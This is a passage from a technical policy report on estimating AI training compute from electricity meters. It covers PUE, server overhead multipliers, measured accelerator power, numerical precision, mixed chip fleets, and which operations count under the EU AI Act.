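PUE also varies over the year. Meta planned for cooling and other mechanical systems to take 300 kilowatts of every 3 megawatts, but in summer they can need more than planned for short periods. Suppose a site's PUE averages 1.20 over the year and 1.30 in summer. If a summer run used 1 million kilowatt-hours, dividing by the annual average gives 833,000 kilowatt-hours of computing, 8% more than the correct 769,000 from the summer figure. The opposite mistake is to apply a peak-load figure to a whole year. Epoch AI assumed a peak PUE of 1.4 when it calculated the accelerators' 41% share, because it wanted to know how much power a site needs at full load. With Google's annual average of 1.09 instead, the share would be about 53%.

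A campus average can cause a larger error. Suppose a company has an old hall with a PUE of 1.5 and a new AI hall with a PUE of 1.1, and the computing equipment in each uses 20 GWh a year. The campus uses 52 GWh, so its PUE is 1.30. Dividing the AI hall's 22 GWh by 1.30 gives 16.9 GWh, which is 15% too low. Outsiders probably make this mistake more than any other, since companies often publish one average for many sites and train their models in the newest ones.

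### Comparing the overhead multipliers

The multipliers that researchers use to allow for the equipment around the accelerators differ partly because they cover different things.

Epoch AI says its factor of 1.82 covers general-purpose processors, network switches and storage, but the factor comes from the rating of a single H100 server, which can include only the switches and storage inside it. Coignion and colleagues use 1.74, based on Epoch AI's newer figures for the GB200. That factor is 1.53 for the server multiplied by 1.14 for computing equipment outside it. The 1.74 therefore covers more equipment than the 1.82, even though it is lower. Multiplying 1.82 by the same 1.14 would give a comparable H100 figure of about 2.07.

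Meta's planning figures roughly agree with 1.74, partly because of the power limit Meta chose for its accelerators. A rack holds 36 accelerators, which Meta limits to 960 watts each, or 34.6 kilowatts together. Meta allows 49.2 kilowatts for the whole rack, about 5.6 for its share of the network that links the accelerators, and about 4.9 for supporting machines such as storage. The total is 1.73 times the accelerators' power. At Nvidia's limit of 1,200 watts per chip, Meta's figures give about 1.56, because the other equipment needs about the same power however hard the accelerators work. A multiplier is therefore valid only for the chip power used to calculate it.

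Other papers use much lower multipliers. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) models a fleet of 155,410 GPUs in which the GPUs draw about 69% of the computing equipment's electricity and their host machines draw the other 31%, a multiplier of 1.45. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) reports experiments that took about 2,020 H100-hours on a Barcelona supercomputer and allows only 30% for processors, memory and networking.

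*Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, multiplies rated accelerator power by PUE without adding power for the rest of the server. It calls the result an upper bound because chips typically draw 60–80% of their rating.

| Source | Multiplier | Hardware | What it adds to the accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.82 | H100 | Other parts of the server |
| Epoch AI | 1.53 | GB200 | Other parts of the server |
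| Coignion and colleagues | 1.74 | GB200 | All other computing equipment |
| Ardestani and colleagues (calculated) | 1.73 | GB200 at 960 watts | All other computing equipment |
| *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (calculated) | 1.45 | Modelled fleet | Host machines |
| *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* | 1.30 | H100 | Processors, memory and networking |
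| *Position* | 1.00 | Various | Nothing |

The choice greatly affects the backward calculation. The Barcelona experiments use an assumed average of 600 watts per H100, so with 30% overhead and a PUE of 1.08, each accelerator-hour takes 0.84 kilowatt-hours. With the same PUE, Epoch AI's 700 watts and overhead multiplier of 1.82 give 1.38 kilowatt-hours. From the hypothetical run's 1 GWh, a regulator would calculate 1.19 million accelerator-hours on the Barcelona assumptions and 727,000 on Epoch AI's.

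### What an H100 server draws

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power draw of a whole server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The server had eight H100s and the usual rating of 10.2 kilowatts. They read its power draw once a minute from the rack's power distribution unit while it trained an image classifier (ResNet) and a model built on Meta's Llama 2 that answers questions about pictures. They also ran programs designed to push the accelerators and general-purpose processors as hard as possible.

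| Activity | Median power (kW) | Time the accelerators were busy |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | – |
| Image classifier, 512 images at a time | 4.68 | 36% |
| Image classifier, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 | 77% |
| Llama-based model | 7.92 | 93% |
| Stress test of accelerators and processors | 8.43 | 100% |

The last column is GPU utilisation as monitoring software defines it, which is the share of time a chip was active, not the share of its peak FLOP/s it achieved. Power rose with activity, and statistical models that link operations to power start from this relationship.

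The highest reading in any test was 8.48 kilowatts, 17% below the rating. Training the Llama-based model typically drew 22% less power than the rating, or 0.99 kilowatts per accelerator instead of 1.28. A regulator that assumed the rated figure would therefore underestimate the accelerator-hours by 22%. The "upper bound" in *Position* applies only to the accelerators. Eight H100s at 700 watts come to 5.6 kilowatts, well below what this server drew in training.

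Latif and colleagues did not separate the accelerators' power from the rest of the server's, so their results don't give v directly. The server used 1.41 times as much power as its accelerators if they ran at their full 700 watts each, or 1.65 times as much if they averaged 600 watts. In the backward calculation, a regulator that knows the whole server's draw doesn't need to divide by v and later by p, the power of one accelerator. It can instead divide the servers' electricity by 0.99 kilowatts per accelerator to get accelerator-hours.

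This is more reliable than combining a multiplier from one source with a chip reading from another. For example, multiplying a measured 600 watts by Epoch AI's 1.82 would give 1.09 kilowatts, which is 10% too high for this server.

The study covered one server. A large training run links thousands of servers, and its accelerators may spend more time waiting for data from one another. The server was also air-cooled, and Latif and colleagues expect that bringing liquid directly to the chips would reduce the fans' share of the electricity. They note that memory, processors and fans differ between manufacturers, even when the accelerators are the same.

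### From one server to a whole site

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, tried to link the power drawn by individual AI jobs to the demand of a whole data centre. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, they recorded power ten times a second on servers that each had four H100s and two general-purpose processors. The jobs included adapting a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and training an image generator on up to 16 servers. They used these recordings to simulate a year at a 10-megawatt site with about 2,840 such servers.

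The simulated site never drew more than about 7.3 megawatts, 73% of its rating, even when every server was busy. This agrees reasonably well with the Brookhaven result and suggests that rated power overstates the demand of a full site as well as that of a single server. Power use can also vary widely during training. The image generator's power use on 16 servers swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts as it alternated between phases of work.

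However, the simulation can't be used to test the step from a building's electricity to its processors' electricity, because its total includes only readings from accelerators and general-purpose processors. It omits cooling, power losses, fans and switches. Vercellino and colleagues suggest that loads outside the computing equipment might add less than 10% at the best large sites, but they did not measure these loads.

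The study is more useful on idle equipment. Each server drew about 420 watts when it had no work. In the simulations, idle servers would have used about a fifth of the electricity if 40% of the servers were busy on average, and about 4% if 80% were busy. Dividing by PUE doesn't remove this electricity, because an idle server still counts as computing equipment. A regulator that attributed all of it to working accelerators would overestimate the compute, especially at a site that was filling up or between jobs. The national model by Smith and colleagues assumes that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power, close to the 18% at Brookhaven.

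Public measurements of Blackwell systems are scarcer. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (November 2026) still bases its model of a site's demand on H100 servers. Meta's paper is the main exception. Meta planned for only 49.2 kilowatts per GB200 rack because the components almost never all draw their maximum power at once, which would take 72.1 kilowatts. After installation, engineers ran a language-model benchmark and sampled the racks' power every three seconds. They found they could raise each accelerator's power limit from 960 to 1,020 watts and still keep the racks close to the planned figure.

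A regulator that used the 72.1 kilowatts for a rack that drew 49.2 would underestimate its running time by 32%. The H100 results suggest a correction of about 20%, but the corrected estimate would still be too low by a wide margin. The regulator would need to know the operator's power limit, a software setting that the operator can change at any time.

### How accurate sensors and software are

Readings from the accelerators' own sensors avoid most of these assumptions. Nvidia's documentation gives an error of about 5% either way, and Vercellino and colleagues cite an independent study that confirmed this figure. For general-purpose processors, they cite a test in which Intel's built-in estimates closely tracked external measurements. They found no similar test for AMD processors, which their own servers use.

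Sensors further from the chip can be less accurate. Meta found that the sensors in its racks' power supplies consistently read too high when checked against an oscilloscope and the sensors on the power panels. The likely reasons are differences in averaging and a cautious design that avoids under-reporting, because an overload could trip a breaker. Engineers largely corrected the bias by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings. A regulator that received uncorrected logs would overestimate the electricity used and couldn't detect the error from the logs alone.

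Software estimators have a different problem in that they cover only the parts they can read. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) tested CodeCarbon, the program behind Hugging Face's emissions field, against a plug-in energy meter. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each experiment. The experiments ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 4090.

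CodeCarbon's estimates tracked changes in actual consumption but were consistently 20–30% too low. Fischer attributes this to hardware CodeCarbon can't measure, such as the power supply, cooling and peripherals. Estimates based on a fixed power rating were worse, with errors of up to 40% in either direction. They were too high for small models, which left the hardware partly unused, and too low for large ones.

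An error that always has the same sign and a similar size is fairly easy to correct, so CodeCarbon logs would be more useful to a regulator than Fischer's headline figure suggests. If the regulator wants only the accelerators' electricity, much of what the program misses is irrelevant. But the 20–30% figure comes from one workstation running trained models, so it should not serve as a standard correction for training on thousands of servers, where the power supplies, fans and cooling are quite different.

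### The error with and without meters

The size of the error depends mainly on where the closest meter is. The table shows what a regulator could conclude about the accelerators' share of the hypothetical run's 1 GWh. It assumes the run's electricity is already separate from everything else at the site.

| What the regulator has | Values it must assume | Accelerators' electricity (kWh) | Highest ÷ lowest |
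|---|---|---|---|
| Building meter, unknown type of site | PUE 1.08–1.49, v 1.30–2.07 | 324,000–712,000 | 2.2 |
| Building meter, modern AI site | PUE 1.08–1.20, v 1.45–1.82 | 458,000–639,000 | 1.4 |
| Meter on all computing equipment (926,000 kWh) | v 1.45–1.82 | 509,000–639,000 | 1.3 |
| Meters on the server racks (812,000 kWh), known server | v 1.41–1.65 | 492,000–576,000 | 1.2 |
| Accelerator sensors | None | Reading ± 5% | 1.1 |

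The ranges for v come from the multipliers and measurements above, so they reflect current disagreement more than any formal margin of error. A regulator that knows only the building's total electricity use and takes its overheads from the literature could be wrong by a factor of two, even without counting uncertainty about how the accelerators used their electricity. Knowing that the site is modern and built for AI narrows the range to about 16% either side of its midpoint. A meter on the computing equipment, which EU rules already require at larger sites, narrows it to about 11%.

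Accelerator sensors give the smallest error, about 5%, compared with about 8% for rack meters. But the developer normally supplies the sensor readings, while the rack meters belong to whoever runs the building. If that is a landlord or a cloud company, a regulator may be better off using the rack meters despite their larger error.

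## From the processors' electricity to arithmetic operations

A regulator that knows how much electricity the accelerators used still has to work out how many operations they performed. That depends on the type of chip, the numerical precision, the power settings and how busy the software kept the chips. These factors can change the amount of training compute obtained from the same electricity by a factor of ten, much more than uncertainty about cooling and server overheads does.

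### Operations per joule

A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in one second, so a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. The conversion rate the regulator needs is:

operations per joule = peak FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ power in watts

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's maximum efficiency as 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt with 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 trillion operations per joule. At 40% utilisation and its full power draw of 700 watts, the chip would perform about 0.57 trillion operations per joule. At that rate, the accelerators in the hypothetical run, which used 509,000 kilowatt-hours (1.83 trillion joules), performed about 1.0 × 10^24 operations, as before.

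The three terms also affect one another. Lowering a chip's power limit slows it down, and switching to a lower precision raises the peak but often makes it harder to keep the chip busy. A regulator that takes the peak from a data sheet, the power from a sensor and the utilisation from an old research paper may be combining figures that never applied to the same machine at the same time.

### What current accelerators can do at each precision

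The table below gives each chip's peak in trillions of FLOP/s. The figure in brackets is the peak divided by rated power, in trillions of operations per joule.

The peaks for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, the two Blackwell versions in most of its recent systems, come from reference notes by Lockwood. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, lists the same figures. Data Center Dynamics reported the peak for Google's Ironwood chip (TPU v7), and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives the peaks for Amazon's chips. Most of the rated powers are in Epoch AI's data on chip sales.

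Amazon's chips are the hardest to assess because the company has said little about their power use. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates about 500 watts for Trainium2. The only evidence for Trainium3 is indirect. An Amazon executive quoted in Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip* gave no wattage but said that the chip would need liquid cooling and that chips of 1,000 watts or more require it. The table therefore assumes 1,000 watts for Trainium3. If the chip draws more, its actual figures per joule are lower than those in the table.

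| Accelerator | Rated power (W) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 990 (1.4) | 1,980 (2.8) | – | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,200 | 2,500 (2.1) | 5,000 (4.2) | 10,000 (8.3) | Lockwood |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,400 | 2,500 (1.8) | 5,000 (3.6) | 15,000 (10.7) | Lockwood |
| Google TPU v7 | 960 | about 2,300 (2.4) | 4,614 (4.8) | – | Data Center Dynamics, Epoch AI |
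| Amazon Trainium2 | about 500 | 667 (1.3) | 1,299 (2.6) | – | AWS, SemiAnalysis |
| Amazon Trainium3 | at least 1,000? | 671 (0.7) | 2,517 (2.5) | 2,517 (2.5) | AWS, Fierce Network |

(The 16-bit figure for the TPU v7 assumes that its peak halves when the number of bits doubles, as it does for most chips.)

Numerical precision affects the conversion from electricity to operations more than the age of the chip does. A GB200 can do 47% more 16-bit operations per joule than an H100, but switching either chip from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles its operations per joule. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI says its understanding is that major AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers in training. A regulator that assumed 16-bit training, which was standard a few years ago, could therefore estimate half the true number of operations even if it identified the chip correctly.

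The gain from 8-bit training is probably smaller than the data sheets suggest. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity industry's research institute produced with Epoch AI, warns that low precision can make training less effective and reduce utilisation. Developers may also use 8-bit numbers for only part of the work, and could still truthfully describe the run as 8-bit training. If half the operations are 8-bit and take half as long as they would at 16-bit, the whole job takes 75% of the time it would take entirely at 16-bit. The chip then does 1.33 times as many operations per second, and about 1.33 times as many per joule if its power stays the same. If 90% of the operations are 8-bit, the gain is 1.82 times.

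Newer chips are generally more efficient, but individual chips can depart from the trend. Epoch AI found that leading chips gain about 40% in operations per joule each year, and EPRI cites a slower rate of 26% for a broader set of 47 chips. According to AWS, Trainium3 has twice Trainium2's 8-bit peak but almost the same 16-bit peak. If Trainium3 draws 1,000 watts or more in 16-bit work, it performs about half as many operations per joule as Trainium2. The GB300 has the same 16-bit peak as the GB200 but a higher rated power, because Nvidia improved its 4-bit performance instead.

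Using the wrong peak speed from the data sheet can cause an even larger error. Manufacturers often advertise "sparse" peaks, which a chip can reach only if many of the numbers it multiplies are zeros that it can skip. The GB200's sparse 16-bit peak is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, twice its ordinary (dense) peak. Trainium3's is 2,517 trillion, nearly four times its dense peak of 671 trillion. Large language models normally train at dense rates, so a regulator that used the sparse peak would overestimate the compute by the same factor.

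Power settings have a smaller effect. In EPRI's white paper, a 1,000-watt version of the B200, the chip inside the GB200, is about 62% more efficient than the H100. The table shows an advantage of only 47% because Nvidia lets the chip draw 1,200 watts in GB200 systems. The extra 20% of power increases speed by only about 11%, so the chip performs about 7% fewer operations per joule. An operator's own power limit, such as Meta's 960 watts, also changes the chip's efficiency.

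The table will soon need rows for new chips. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports Google's claim that its next TPUs double Ironwood's performance per watt. Tom's Hardware gives peak 4-bit speeds of 12,600 trillion FLOP/s for the training version, the TPU 8t, and 35,000 trillion for Nvidia's coming Rubin chip. Manufacturers now quote 4-bit speeds for training, which suggests that numerical precision will remain a large source of uncertainty.

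### The same electricity in a mixed fleet

AI companies usually have more than one kind of accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025, chip designers shipped about 127,000 H100s and H200s, 347,000 B200s, 541,000 B300s, 575,000 Trainium2s and 729,000 of Google's earlier TPU v6e. Chips typically stay in service for three to six years, according to Epoch AI, so older and newer ones run side by side. Anthropic's suppliers give it access to chips from three designers.

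The main phase of a training run usually uses one type of accelerator, because chips of different speeds are awkward to coordinate, but later phases may use another. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8t as a chip for the main phase of training and the TPU 8i as a chip for running finished models and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. A developer that followed this division would train one model on two types of chip that perform different numbers of operations per joule.

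Suppose the hypothetical developer has H100s, GB200s and Trainium2s, and a regulator knows only that together they used 509,000 kilowatt-hours on the run. Suppose also that all the chips draw their rated power.

| How the developer used the electricity | Precision | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third on each type | 16-bit | 25% | 7.4 × 10^23 |
| All on H100s | 16-bit | 40% | 1.0 × 10^24 |
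| A third on each type | 16-bit | 40% | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| A third on each type | 8-bit | 30% | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| A third on each type | 8-bit | 40% | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 80% on GB200s, 10% on each of the others | 8-bit | 40% | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The highest total is almost four times the lowest, and none of these arrangements is unusual. With ten times the electricity, the range would be 7.4 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25, and the regulator could not tell whether the model had crossed the European threshold.

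The range is wider still if the regulator knows nothing about the chips. The run's compute could then be anything from 4.9 × 10^23 to 5.3 × 10^24 operations, a factor of 11, assuming the developer used any chip in the table except Trainium3, with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and at 20% to 60% utilisation. Knowing that the chips were H100s narrows the range to a factor of six, and knowing that they used 16-bit numbers narrows it to three. If the regulator could also establish that utilisation was between 35% and 45%, the range would narrow to a factor of 1.3.

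The type of chip is the easiest of these facts to establish without relying on the developer, because sellers, cloud companies and landlords all have records of it. Precision is harder because the developer sets it in software. Utilisation is more awkward because developers normally calculate it from a compute figure, dividing the number of operations implied by the model's design by the number the chips could have done at their peak in the same time. A developer that understated its training tokens would therefore understate its utilisation in proportion.

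### Bitcoin, where the amount of computation is public

Bitcoin shows how much uncertainty the hardware alone can cause. The computers that maintain its ledger, called miners, repeat a fixed calculation called a hash enormous numbers of times, competing to produce a result that meets a target. The target's difficulty and how often miners meet it are public, so anyone can estimate the total number of hashes quite accurately. But nobody has a complete record of the machines that performed them or the electricity they used.

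The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index estimates the electricity used to mine Bitcoin by multiplying the number of hashes by the energy each one takes on an assumed mix of machines. Until 2023 the index gave equal weight to every recent model of machine that would have been profitable to run. This overstated the share of old, inefficient machines when the price of Bitcoin was high, because almost any machine was profitable then. In August 2023 the index's researchers adopted a mix with more new machines, and their estimate for 2021 fell from 104 to 89 terawatt-hours, although the number of hashes had not changed.

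A regulator checking training compute would work in the other direction, from electricity to operations, but would need the same ratio. If miners really used 89 terawatt-hours in 2021, someone who metered that electricity and applied the old mix of machines would have calculated 14% too few hashes. The 14% gap is between two central estimates by the same research group. The index's lower and upper limits are much further apart. The lower limit assumes that every miner has the most efficient machine available, and the upper limit assumes that every miner has the least efficient one that still makes money.

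Computation should be harder to estimate from electricity use for AI training than for Bitcoin mining. A hash is always the same calculation, with no choice of precision, and specialised mining machines do almost nothing else, so the energy per hash is nearly fixed for each model of machine. An AI accelerator's energy per operation also depends on how the developer uses it.

### Why power is a poor gauge of useful work

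An accelerator uses electricity to do arithmetic, but also to store numbers, fetch them from memory, exchange them with other chips and wait. When better software increases its output, its power therefore rises much less. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) brings together measurements that show this well, although its subject is forecasting electricity demand.

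The runs analysed include two Brookhaven image-classifier tests. Processing 512 images at a time, the server spent much of its time moving data in and out of memory, drew an average of 4.6 kilowatts and took 26.8 hours. Processing 4,096 at a time, it drew an average of 5.76 kilowatts and took 5.25 hours. The second run drew 25% more power but finished about five times as fast, so it used 30 kilowatt-hours instead of 123. If both runs involved the same total number of operations, as they would if the server went through the images the same number of times, the second performed about four times as many operations per joule.

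A regulator that knew the slower run's energy use but assumed the faster run's efficiency would overestimate the slower run's compute fourfold. Commercial developers have a strong incentive to avoid such inefficiency, and Newkirk and colleagues exclude the slower run from their final model because they consider it atypical. But small experiments, early test runs and unusual model designs may well be similarly inefficient, and the same meters record their electricity use.

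Communication between servers has a similar effect. The same data includes runs that fine-tuned, or further trained, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model until it reached a set score. One server took 30 minutes and used 3.4 kilowatt-hours. Eight servers processing batches of the same size took about five minutes and used 5.4 kilowatt-hours, about 60% more energy for roughly the same result. Some of the difference may come from startup, which takes up a larger share of a five-minute job, and the two runs may not have needed exactly the same number of steps. But part of the extra electricity probably went to the links between servers and to chips waiting for one another's results.

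This waiting is unavoidable in large runs. Newkirk and colleagues found that power dipped repeatedly during language model training, when the servers exchanged results or loaded new data. Power was steadier during the training of image classifiers. A record of these dips might help a regulator recognise a training run, but the average power would not show how many operations the processors performed between them.

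Temperature and clock speed complicate the comparison further. H100s adjust their voltage and clock speed to the workload and their temperature. Better cooling lets a chip run faster for longer, which can raise its power draw more than its speed, but cooler circuits also waste less energy. Newkirk and colleagues do not settle which effect is larger, and recommend testing the same job on the same chips under different cooling systems.

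### Predicting power from operations

Newkirk and colleagues built their model from the Brookhaven measurements and those that Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company, had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. All the servers held eight H100s, like Brookhaven's, and the largest runs used 64 of them. The full data set has 116,646 power readings from nine training jobs, weighted so that each job counts equally. The researchers left two of the jobs out of the final fit, one because of the memory problem and the other to use as a test.

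They then estimated how many operations each server performed in one iteration, which is a single cycle of processing a batch of data and adjusting the model. Their preferred equation for a language model is:

server power in kilowatts = 1.86 + 6.89 × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)

Here x is the number of operations per iteration on each server, and 1.86 kilowatts is the power of an idle server. As x grows, power rises quickly at first and then levels off. The equation for image classifiers is the same except that 6.28 replaces 6.89.

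The model's estimates of each job's energy use had an average error of 11.4%, compared with 27% when each job's duration was multiplied by the accelerators' rated power and 37% when the whole server's rated power was used. On four jobs that the model had not been fitted to, its average error was 5.4%. These jobs resembled the original ones, and none of the runs came near the size of a commercial run, so the model's advantage over rated power is better established than the exact percentages.

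This improves forecasts of electricity use. For a cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, the model gives 49 gigawatt-hours, compared with 68 from the servers' rated power.

However, the model calculates power from operations, and the flat part of the curve makes it almost useless for calculating operations from power. In the team's data, eight servers fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 7.73 kilowatts each, and 64 servers training a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 averaged 7.67. Despite the similar power, each GPT-3 server performed an estimated 9.4 × 10^16 operations per iteration, about forty times the 2.3 × 10^15 estimated for each Llama server.

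Those figures are operations per iteration, not per second. The comparison shows that a regulator can't determine operations per iteration, the quantity on which the model is based, from power. It doesn't show that one server was forty times faster than the other, because an iteration with forty times as many operations may take about forty times as long. To calculate total operations, a regulator would also need to know the number of iterations.

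It is safer to leave a third run, of a 13-billion-parameter Llama at Brookhaven, out of the comparison because its listed 6 × 10^18 operations per iteration looks like an error. By the parameter formula, a model of that size would have to process about 77 million tokens in one iteration to use that many operations, but the batch contained only eight pieces of text. Including the run would increase the difference to about 2,600 times.

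When the equation is run backwards to estimate operations from power, small differences in power produce enormous differences in the result. With logarithms to base 10, a power of 7.16 kilowatts corresponds to about 10^17 operations per iteration, and a reading only 1% higher corresponds to about eleven times as many. At 7.7 kilowatts, close to what the servers actually drew, the equation gives more than 10^28 operations in a single iteration, a thousand times the European threshold for an entire training run. An equation that predicts power to within 11% can be sound for that purpose and still fail completely in reverse. Newkirk and colleagues never propose using it this way.

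The flat curve does help with the earlier step from the servers' electricity to accelerator-hours, because power changes little from one large job to another. Energy is therefore good evidence of accelerator-hours, even though it is poor evidence of how many operations the accelerators performed.

### Estimating operations from power on two GPUs

In 2026 a research fellow working on ways to verify international AI agreements tried to estimate operations from power, as a regulator would need to do. The test used a workstation with two Nvidia V100s, an older type of GPU that AI companies once used for their largest models. The estimator had access to readings from the machine but not to the code or the data.

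The researcher wrote a program that imitates language model training on random tokens, and ran it in 91 configurations that varied the model's size and shape, the sequence length and the batch size. The researcher dropped the three configurations that kept the GPUs busy less than 80% of the time, because a commercial developer would try to avoid such waste. That left 88 workloads, each run ten times.

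The true number of operations came from FlopCounterMode, a tool in the PyTorch software that records the size of every matrix the program multiplies and calculates how many operations this takes. For example, multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes about 2 × m × k × n operations. The total is the number of operations the model mathematically requires, whatever the chip does internally.

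The first estimator used energy, memory activity and the traffic between the two GPUs:

operations = (energy above idle − energy for memory − energy for links − fixed overhead × time) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher fitted the unknown values on two-thirds of the workloads, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The formula's median error was 15.1% with the power, memory and link readings, and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network, which could pick up more complicated patterns, reached 10.4% using all three signals and the length of the run.

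These results are encouraging. The researcher had adjusted the number of steps to make every workload run for about the same time, so the estimator couldn't have succeeded by predicting the amount of work from run time alone. An error of 10% to 13% would also be well within the European Commission's 30% margin.

The experiment doesn't conflict with the measurements on H100 servers. Newkirk and colleagues related average power to the size of one iteration, while the V100 estimator related a run's total energy to its total operations. The estimator also benefited greatly from being trained on similar jobs on the same machine. Every workload used 16-bit numbers and kept both GPUs busy, so the energy per operation probably varied much less than it would across a company's fleet.

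An earlier version of the experiment suggests that the problem gets harder as the hardware becomes more complicated. The same researcher first tested the idea on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from Nvidia that uses at most 25 watts. Of 26 configurations, 21 kept its GPU busy enough to include. The average error was 4.5%, although in 59% of the random divisions at least one workload was off by more than 10%. Average and median errors aren't strictly comparable, but the simple formula was clearly less accurate on the two larger chips than on this small one.

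A modern cluster has tens of thousands of accelerators, connected within servers and by a network between them. The V100 workstation had no such network, and the imitation models were far smaller than commercial ones. Links between chips made little difference to the estimates with two GPUs, but they could matter a great deal when thousands of chips wait for one another.

Precision is a more immediate obstacle. The researcher used only 16-bit numbers, the lowest precision the V100 handles. Suppose an estimator used an energy per operation derived from 16-bit work on an H100, and the developer then trained in 8-bit at the same power and utilisation. The chip would do twice as many operations per joule, so the estimate would be half the true total. The estimator would also need a separate calibration for each type of chip, and a way to tell how much of the electricity each type had used.

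The first estimator was also off by more than 20% on many of the 88 workloads, which the median doesn't show. A regulator investigating one model can't rely on errors cancelling out across many. None of these workloads was designed to mislead the estimators, and the estimates got worse when the researcher designed training runs to do so.

To use the method on a developer's cluster, a regulator would have to arrange for training jobs with a known number of operations to run on that cluster's chips, at each precision the developer uses. It would probably have to repeat these jobs whenever the developer changed the chips' power limits or made a major change to its training software. This would be much more intrusive than reading an electricity meter, but the regulator could then use its own measurements instead of the developer's reported utilisation.

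## Which operations belong to the declared training run

An electricity meter records the electricity used for all the work a developer's machines do, but a declaration of training compute covers only the operations the law counts. In the backward calculation, the run's share of the electricity (s) and the legal correction (k) have to account for this difference. A regulator can't set either without deciding where the training run begins and ends.

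### What the Commission and the Joint Research Centre study count

Under recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative training compute includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining (the main phase, in which a language model learns to predict text), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

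Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They would count an operation if it updates the released model's parameters, or if it creates material that is used for those updates and depends on the model's current state. They would exclude work that another developer could reuse.

| Activity | Does the Commission count it? | Do Erben and colleagues? |
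|---|---|---|
| Work lost in a crash | Guidelines silent, probably no | Probably no |
| Scaling experiments | No | No |
| Discarded branches | No, if only people learned from them | No |
| Private synthetic data | Yes, including rejected samples | No, if reusable |
| Public synthetic data | No | No |
| Training a teacher model | No | No |
| Running a teacher for its student | Guidelines silent, probably yes | Yes |
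| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Guidelines silent, probably yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Serving customers | No | No |

Exclusions are optional under the guidelines, which say that a provider "need not" include the listed items. Two providers with identical histories could therefore declare different totals while both following the guidelines. Under both documents, every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

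**Failed and restarted runs.** Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. After a crash, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. The lost operations did not contribute to the finished model, so they probably don't count. The Commission accepts either the parameter-based formula, which omits them automatically, or the hardware-based formula, which includes the lost hours unless the developer subtracts them. If the hypothetical developer's run lost 3 of its 30 days this way, the hardware estimate would be about 11% higher than the parameter estimate.

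Declared compute can also fall short of the work the chips do in runs that never crash. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The Commission excludes this repeated work from declared compute. Training usually takes six operations per parameter for each token. Repeating the whole prediction step would add two more, so the chips would do a third more work than declared.

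**Scaling experiments and discarded branches.** Before a large run, developers train smaller models to predict how the large one will turn out, and they abandon many versions along the way. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Erben and colleagues also exclude these experiments, arguing that they advance the field in general more than any one model. The Commission's wording may become hard to apply if an AI system runs the experiments and uses the results to choose the next training recipe, because it is unclear whether a human has learned the lesson in that case.

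A branch that looked like a discarded experiment counts toward the declared run if the developer merges its parameters into the released model. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the combined parameters. Erben and colleagues mostly agree, but for a model assembled from existing ones, they would count only the largest component. In their example, a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations, which they would count as 10^25 and the Commission would count as 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could use this exception to hide compute.

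The two documents differ most on synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model produces. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the operations for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data, because it resembles any other dataset and an auditor would struggle to tell which model had produced it. They concede that recital 111 supports counting it. The Commission's reading fits the Act better, and the Commission will enforce that reading.

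In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 used compute equal to about 25% of that used for pretraining, which the essay calls an extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the data, so a meter at the site where phi-4 trained would not have recorded that work if GPT-4o ran elsewhere. A developer that buys data this way may also be unable to calculate the operations used to generate it, because it knows how many tokens it received but not the size of the model that wrote them.

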